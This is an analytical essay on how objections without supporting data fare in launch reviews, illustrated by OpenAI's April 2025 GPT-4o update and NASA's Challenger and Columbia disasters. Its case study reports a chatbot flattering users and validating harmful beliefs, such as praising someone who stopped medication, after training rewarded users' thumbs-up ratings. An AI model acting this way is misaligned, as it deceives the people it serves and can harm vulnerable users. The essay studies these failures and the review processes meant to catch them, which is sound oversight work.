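# Formal dissent and escalation of unmeasured concerns before a product launch

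## What a launch review decides and what an objection can do

A launch review is the process in which a developer decides whether to release a new or updated product to users. Space agencies hold similar reviews before flights, and drug regulators hold them before trials. Sooner or later, someone involved in a review believes that the flight, trial or product is unsafe but has no data to prove it. Organisations have procedures for this situation, which differ mainly in how much power they give the person who objects. In formal dissent, a person puts a disagreement on record and asks higher management to decide it. Other procedures require a manager to answer an objection in writing, or let any worker stop the work immediately.

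AI developers now face the same situation. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release the models they have in-house. Ordinary chatbot updates raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale and much more often.

### How a chatbot update reaches users

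The best public description of the steps in a launch review is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), which explains how the company trains and reviews updates to ChatGPT. OpenAI published it just after withdrawing an update that made the chatbot flatter its users. Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) calls the review stages standard practice, so other large developers probably follow similar steps.

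Before a launch review, engineers fine-tune a base model, which has already learned to continue text, on sample answers from people or older models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the result. Teams test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate. Changes that looked good alone can do harm together, which is one reason the candidate needs its own review.

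The candidate model next goes through offline evaluations, which test it on prepared questions before any user sees it. These cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, for one update in spring 2025, engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety.

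Experts inside the company also talk to the candidate model, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check". These testers are designers who know the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. They judge whether the answers feel helpful and respectful, and give that judgement in words. OpenAI also invites outside specialists to try its most capable models on real tasks from their own fields.

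Safety tests have more influence, because a bad result can block the launch. In 2025 they mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help and, for the most capable models, cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confidently making up facts), but it used those results mainly to track progress and rarely to block a launch.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a further step. Engineers take recent conversations from users who allow it, delete the old model's reply, let the candidate model write a new one and search the results for misbehaviour. Their forecasts of how often a given kind of misbehaviour would appear after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with occasional errors of about tenfold.

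The last step is the A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure. They also place the vibe check after the A/B test for that spring's update, whereas OpenAI lists it before. The order matters because an expert who objects after the A/B test is objecting to a version that users have already preferred.

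Someone then has to weigh all these signals, which Lambert puts on the order of hundreds, and decide whether to launch. The answer can be a yes with conditions. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI attached stronger safeguards to the release of Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its hacking ability. The first decision is about use inside the company, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring. Many launches are much smaller. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that one model spends reasoning before it replies on two of its settings, because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened a third setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February. An objection procedure that suits Astra would be excessive for that change.

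### Doubts without a number

An unquantified concern is an objection based on judgement or observation that the reviewers have no test to measure. A rival company's test doesn't count, because the reviewers can't use it.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people building products on language models, distinguishes four things that people often confuse in launch discussions. A construct is the quality one cares about, such as helpfulness. A measurement is any way of observing it, and a metric is a measurement that gives a number. A criterion is the level that counts as good enough. On these definitions, expert judgement is a measurement but not a metric. A tester who reports that a model feels wrong has therefore observed something, but the review lacks a number for it and a threshold to compare that number with.

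Some concerns could be measured, but nobody has done it yet. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user. OpenAI had no launch test for it in April 2025, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. This first kind of concern calls for building the test, and a short delay may be enough time to do so.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) tried to show that turning a hunch into a measurement can be partly automated. They rewrote standard coding problems to suit a described user and had language models judge the answers by that user's preferences. When the user was a beginner, one model's win rate against a rival rose from 3% on the original wording to 77% on the personalised version. Models stood in for people throughout, so this is a proof of concept, but it suggests that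 some hunches can be measured with little effort.

The second kind of concern is harder, because no measure exists yet. Google's team for NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcasts, wanted to know whether the results were entertaining, but van der Maden and colleagues report that ordinary rating scales were inadequate, especially for humour. In other cases the available test is too limited. OpenAI's simulation replays a single reply, so it largely misses an unhealthy dependence that grows over weeks of conversation. The company also does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and if each sent one message a week, a fault that rare would still occur 4,000 times a week. Waiting a fortnight does not help much with concerns like these unless somebody has an idea of what to look for.

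The third kind is judgements of taste or values. When OpenAI replaced its default model with GPT-5 in August 2025, outside psychiatrists found the new model safer, while some users called it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. A survey could establish how many people felt this way, but not whether a chatbot ought to be anyone's friend. Someone with authority has to decide that, and a dissenter can fairly ask for the reason.

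A reviewer often cannot tell which kind of concern they have. "It feels off" may be a matter of taste, or the first sign of a fault that someone could write a test for in an afternoon. This kind of judgement is common in the field. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort. They argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to systems whose answers vary from one run to the next, and that better metrics will not make them redundant. Of 51 volunteers whom Itzhak and colleagues surveyed, 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. The volunteers were mostly technical people who had answered a call on social media, and the survey does not show whether their impressions or the scores were more reliable.

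### From voice to veto

A person with an unmeasured concern can object to the launch. The powers an organisation may give that objection can be ranked by how much they constrain the decision-maker.

1. The objector is heard, and the decision-maker may carry on as before. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives their worry that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing; according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, the release deadlines won.
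2. The objection goes on record, where others can find it later. OpenAI's staff argued in memos and on Slack, the office messaging service, over whether a companion app called Replika should use the company's technology.
3. The objector has a right to a reply with reasons, which puts a duty to answer on the decision-maker. An American federal agency that proposes a rule must respond to the significant comments it receives from the public.
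4. The objection goes to a higher decision-maker, a step known as escalation. A NASA engineer who disagrees with a manager's decision can ask the manager's superiors to settle it.
5. The objection pauses the decision for a set time. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, after which the Commons can pass them without its consent.
6. The objector has a veto, and nobody can overrule it. One permanent member of the UN Security Council can defeat a resolution that the other fourteen members support.

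The first three rungs change neither the decision nor its date, so they cause almost no delay. The fourth takes some of a senior person's time and perhaps a few days. Only the fifth gives an objector control over the schedule. Organisations can also combine rungs, for example by pausing a launch until a named manager has answered the objection in writing.

It is not always clear how much power a rule gives an objector. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. This seems to let an objector stop a launch, but the company did not say whose doubt would suffice or who would judge it. The promise gives testers a better chance of persuading the people who decide, but no power to make them stop.

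### Two errors, and the pull of the number

A launch review can go wrong by approving a faulty product or by delaying a sound one. Statisticians call such errors type I and type II errors. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) presents a theory of organisational reliability that covers both, and applies it to NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A later book, Heimann (1997), compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, which can approve a harmful drug or keep a useful one from patients.

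Giving more people the power to stop a launch makes it less likely that a bad product ships but more likely that a good one is held back, because some of those people will be wrong. Whether holds are worthwhile depends heavily on how often they are wrong, and there is reason to think it is often. Lambert, who is sympathetic to the testers, says that weird models are common in development and that it can be very hard to pin down what is off about them. People must therefore feel uneasy before many launches that turn out fine.

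Delay also has disadvantages. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A year later, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI conceded that its "safety cases", which require stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, slow its releases, but it considered the added confidence worth it. On the day of the decision, the losses from waiting are certain and have a date, while harm from launching is only possible.

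Suppose a launch review has to weigh a favourable A/B test against a tester's misgivings. There are good reasons to side with the test, since it reflects the reactions of many users, while the misgivings come from a few people who may simply dislike change. But people also give numbers more weight than they deserve. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people chose between options that were each better in one respect. They varied only which respect appeared as a number and which as words or a picture.

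In one experiment, 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the firm, and the other was more likely to stay. Participants had a key that translated words into percentages ("almost certain" meant 95%), so every group had the same information. When both likelihoods appeared as percentages, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both appeared in words, 32.7% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when advancement appeared as a percentage and retention in words, and fell to 21.8% when the formats were swapped.

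Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to ease of comparison, since people can subtract one number from another at a glance. They found no sign that participants took the presence of a number as a hint that the quality mattered more. People who hired a worker for a paid task earned 6% less when the less useful of two test scores was the numerical one. The bias toward numbers was stronger among people who feel comfortable with them, whether or not they are good with them, so engineers may be especially prone to it. Lambert writes from experience that trusting the measurable over the gut check is at the core of how researchers and engineers work. However, the participants in the experiments were individuals making small choices, so applying the results to a launch committee is an inference.

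A doubt probably gets less weight in a real review than it did in the experiments, since reviewers have no key for translating "feels off" into a percentage. Chicago Booth reports the researchers' advice that a presenter who cannot quantify something should stress its magnitude. A tester could do this by describing how bad the harm might be and how many people it might reach. But a tester with a concern of the second kind may not know either of these things, and everyone who wants a hearing has a motive to make the harm sound large, which leads to more false alarms.

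An objector who can only voice a doubt in the same meeting where the metrics are presented starts at a disadvantage, even when the doubt is right. A veto would remove that disadvantage, but it would also let every mistaken objector hold up the launch. Which power on the ladder gets true warnings heard while keeping false alarms tolerable?

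## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts overruled by test results

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update did well in the company's tests, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had a doubt about it that they could not measure. The company relied on the test results and released the update, then had to withdraw it within days.

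### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April and expected users to notice little. Its *Model Release Notes* described the update in one short paragraph, which mentioned better use of memory, better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.

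Users began to complain almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT said the idea had potential. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists list more serious examples, including a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

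OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Such a change is quick because it needs no retraining, but it does not alter the model itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested that sycophancy cannot simply be switched off once training has built it into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

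On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday.

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the personality too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

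OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It disclosed their doubts on 2 May, in the longer account that also describes how it reviews its updates.

### How training came to favour flattery

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

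Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on the primary signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 8 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80%, the honest answer wins by 8.8 to 8.2. If it counts for 70%, the flattering answer wins by 8.3 to 8.2. Training then pushes the model towards flattery in similar cases, although the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so nobody outside the company knows how large the shift was.

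Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor guide here because the person who rates the answer also asked the question. Someone who asks whether his business plan is brilliant is likely to enjoy hearing that it is. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase, and he suspects that the reward based on these ratings was too easy to increase.

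### Why the tests looked good

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was a weaker safeguard than a test with real users should have been. Training had taught the model to earn thumbs-up, and the test then counted them. A good result confirmed that the training had worked, but could not show whether a thumbs-up meant the answer was helpful.

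The way OpenAI chose the candidate probably made this worse. Engineers A/B tested a handful of versions, including one that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If the versions differed in how much they flattered users, picking the one users liked best would tend to select a more flattering one.

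In the A/B test, users coming back more often counted in the update's favour, but it's also unclear whether this was a good sign. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may simply use chatbots more.

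Rare harm also has little effect on an average. After a later model's release in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, that would be 70 people. The update could have made all 70 worse without visibly changing the average rating. An A/B test also only compares a new version with the one in use. Since users already had a sycophantic version, the test could not have revealed a fault that both versions shared.

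### What the testers reported

By OpenAI's account, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for a while.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

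The two accounts may be compatible, since the team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone writing the word in a test report on HH. OpenAI may also have understated the warning, or the employees may have remembered it as sharper than it was, since by November everyone knew what had been wrong. The difference matters because a warning of sycophancy, unlike a feeling that something was off, could have led straight to a test.

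The company had other hints that did not come from test results. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. There is no sign that anyone connected these messages with the testers' doubts in April.

### How the objection fared

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". With the choice framed this way, the testers were likely to be overruled, because they had no measurement of the fault, no name for it and no estimate of its harm, while good scores and satisfied users favored launching. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model.

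OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while the testers collected the answers that bothered them and someone looked for a pattern. The over-the-top language that the Model Behavior team describes would probably have been easy to spot in a page of examples. The company has not said whether anyone suggested this.

It isn't known who made the decision, either. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say that he approved it over the testers' objection. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking how the release had been approved and who was accountable for it. Apart from the Slack channel, there is no known record of the objection from before the launch, and no known reply to the people who raised it. On the ladder of powers in the previous section, the testers reached the first rung, because the company heard them, and perhaps the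 second, because some of their discussion survived in writing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), argues for giving testers' doubts much more weight. He compares a bad vibe check to a fence across a road, which nobody should remove before finding out why it is there. If the company cannot explain what feels off, he argues, it must not launch. He would also give the testers as a group a veto, so that the people who want to launch would have to convince them.

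Mowshowitz is right that asking "what exactly feels off?" would have helped OpenAI in April. As a general rule, though, his proposal could delay a launch indefinitely, because such feelings can be very hard to pin down, as Lambert points out. The rule needs a time limit or someone with the authority to end the search for an explanation.

### The case for the company

Lambert calls the episode a training and evaluation error. He rejects the view, which he says some respected people in the field hold, that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, and he thinks the company handled the response very well. He has talked to people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories, and says they don't think about increasing user retention at all. This seems to conflict with the importance of return rates in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report, but the people who train a model can have different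 priorities from those who choose which version to launch.

Lambert also gives a reason not to react too strongly. He believes the best models tend to be those closest to going too far, and he wonders whether the withdrawn version was a far better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If testers could block every model that felt strange, some of the best ones might never reach users. A heavy review process would also be a frequent burden, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year and would have had to repeat the process every couple of months. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but even Mowshowitz, who wants more testing, thinks that some launches are small.

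The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it reversed the mistake within days. A chatbot update is much easier to take back than a rocket, so a wrong launch decision does less harm and a review can accept more risk. But OpenAI caught this fault quickly because it was so blatant that users were mocking it in public. GG, which flattered users more mildly, had been the default for about a month and became the default again after the rollback. Georgetown Law's technologists warn that more skilful sycophancy will be harder to detect. Being able to reverse a launch quickly is therefore a good reason to accept risks that people will notice at once, but a weak reason to accept slower ones.

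Withdrawing a model also gets harder once people are attached to it. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. When the company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report, put its remaining users at 0.1% of the total, or about 800,000 people. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, company officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

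### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its two accounts, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced several changes. The table lists the main changes alongside the evidence outsiders have been able to see since.

| Promise of April and May 2025 | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch review | The company concluded that work on such tests, already under way, needed to go faster, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
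| Approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good | No public example of a launch blocked in this way in the release notes |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI described its simulation of a launch on past conversations in June 2026 |
| Offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase | No mention of such a phase in the release notes up to August 2026 |
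| Announce even subtle updates | OpenAI announced small changes of tone in January, February, March and May 2026 |
| Explain known limitations with each update | OpenAI listed faults with a voice update in June 2025, but none with the tone updates of 2026 |
| Let users choose among several default personalities | Users could do this by November 2025 |

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals is the one that would have changed the outcome in April, and it is the hardest to check. The company's release notes cover updates that reached users, so they would not show a launch that testers stopped. Mowshowitz reads the promise as a form of veto but sees no specific commitment not to make the same decision again. Georgetown Law reported that by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

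In June 2025 OpenAI acted on a measured problem when it withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The monitoring worked as intended, though only after the launch and only because the problem could be counted. The case does not show that a tester's unease would now have the same effect.

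There is some evidence that the commercial pressure behind the April decision remained. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reports that during a later push, some staff raised concerns about relying more on user feedback, given what had happened when earlier versions relied on it too heavily. The report is thin and does not include any response to these concerns.

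In April 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but as Mowshowitz pointed out, it never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In March 2026 the company wrote that an update to its default model's tone "directly reflects user feedback". In the same note it acknowledged that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. So it still relies largely on users to find problems that its tests miss. That can work well for faults that annoy people, but it may not catch sycophancy, which many people like.

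On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for its records on sycophancy, user retention and child safety, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October eight states sued the company, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has established these claims, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). If the subpoena covers the documents from the April 2025 review, they could show who approved the update and whether anyone answered the testers.

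## Challenger and Columbia: engineers asked to prove the danger

Unlike the testers who doubted OpenAI's update, the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 could name the fault exactly. They lost the argument too, partly because they could not quantify the danger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its seven astronauts died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces the testimony of most of the people who took part in the decision.

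### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. At ignition, the gas pushed the first ring into the gap but also bent the joint open, so the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Cold makes rubber hard, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared a cold O-ring to a brick being shoved into a crack and a warm one to a sponge. He feared that the first ring would seal too late, when the joint had opened too far for the second to take over.

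On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C) on any previous flight. That evening 34 people joined a telephone conference between Thiokol and the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters.

Boisjoly's best evidence came from that coldest flight, a year earlier. In both boosters, soot had blown past the first O-ring and turned the grease behind it jet black, and in one booster this extended around nearly a third of the joint. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

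Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, had reasonable replies. Another flight had leaked soot at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the deciding factor. In two bench tests, an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. NASA's launch rules set no minimum temperature for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Mulloy remarked that with such a limit the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. NASA officials later maintained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

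Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly went through his photographs of the soot again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said this had to be a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers. They told NASA that the data on the effects of cold were inconclusive and recommended launching, arguing that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as it had on the worst previous flight and still seal.

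Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had already done all he could. Marshall's staff had not heard the argument inside Thiokol, because its managers had muted the line, so they thought the company had changed its mind. William Lucas, Marshall's director, was certain that he would have taken a different view if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

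### Where the warning stopped

Approval for a shuttle launch passed up through four levels, from the contractors to project managers such as Mulloy, then to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. Reinartz's deputy had advised him to warn Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships due to recover the boosters from a stormy sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later maintained that his own level had resolved the matter and that no launch rule had required him to report it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

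The written record did not help them either. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Marshall made O-ring erosion a formal constraint on launching, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing this one while his team was still looking for a fix, and he told the Rogers Commission he did so because he had been asked to. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy called an error.

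Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, also failed to get a warning across on the morning of the launch. Thick ice had formed on the launch tower, and the company could not predict where the pieces would fly when the engines lit. The president of Rockwell's space transportation division wanted NASA to understand that launching was unsafe, but his representatives at the launch site told Aldrich that they could not assure safety. Aldrich took this to mean that the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify, and he went ahead. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but still thought the decision to launch was questionable. It also concluded that the ice did not cause the accident.

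### The numbers that nobody had put together

During the telephone conference, the participants discussed a plot of the temperature of each flight that had suffered O-ring damage. The seven flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no clear trend. The plot left out every flight without damage, because people thought those flights provided no information about the effect of temperature. But according to the Rogers Commission, only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged O-rings, while all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below did.

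If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because I chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, did the full analysis in 1989. They fitted a logistic regression, a curve giving the probability of O-ring damage at each temperature, to data from 23 of the earlier flights, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students that reprints their article's introduction, Cherry wonders whether the trend would have been visible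 even without the missing flights if the warmest flight on the plot had had one damaged ring instead of two.

The 13% estimate is weakened by extrapolating to 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data. Thiokol's engineers had refused to extrapolate in this way. The authors also knew which joint had failed, but comparing cold and warm flights required neither a model nor hindsight. Someone could have measured Boisjoly's concern before the launch, and most of the data were already in the files.

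NASA's habits partly explain why nobody had done it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how the agency resisted calculating the probability of failures, and quotes its former head of reliability as saying that statistics "don't count for anything". Managers still asked Boisjoly for a number, though they did not use such calculations themselves.

### Columbia: the pictures nobody took

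On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a block of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on the second day of the 16-day flight. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

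Engineers and managers made three requests for such pictures. The head of the photo group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to arrange them. An engineering contractor asked another manager, Lambert Austin, who rang the Defense Department to find out what was possible. The third came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. On 21 January the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed his engineering managers to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Because he went through the engineering department, the mission's managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

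On 22 January, after calls from Hale and Austin, the military began working on the request for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about it and asked four managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None knew of one. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Turning the shuttle for the pictures would also have interrupted the crew's experiments. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

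The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal. A manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". To show such a need, the team had to show that the damage was probably serious, and it needed the pictures to do that. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but he did not send it. Two safety officials had also heard about the possible request, and the more senior one left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

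Without pictures, the team had to calculate the damage. It used Crater, a formula that predicts how deep an object will cut into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger than the largest object engineers had checked Crater against. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small objects and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer.

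For the reinforced carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, the team relied on a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that an object would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that it would not break through because foam is lighter than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed it further, and the managers never got a full account of the uncertainties. On 1 February, as Columbia was returning home, hot gas entered through a hole in that edge. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

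At Columbia the engineers did have numbers, some of them alarming, but used their own judgement to explain them away. Ham's team had also heard from a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, who told them to expect only minor repairs. The engineers did agree that they needed to see the wing, and pictures were a modest request. The board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have succeeded, but its chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported for *Flight International*.

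### How the burden of proof moved

Before a shuttle flight, contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready, so not knowing how a part would behave was a reason to wait. On the eve of Challenger's launch, the burden of proof reversed, and not knowing how the O-rings would behave in the cold became a reason to launch. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Rogers Commission, and he could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Previously, he had always had to show that the motor was ready, and he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

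Nobody could have met this standard, because the managers were asking for certainty about a danger that was a matter of probability. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, since five of them held.

Columbia's engineers also had to show that the wing was in danger before anyone would help them find out. In both cases, this demand came after a formal review had accepted the risk. NASA had certified Challenger for flight on 15 January, and a review in late 2002 had accepted foam loss as safe. An engineer who objected after that was also contradicting a decision his superiors had signed.

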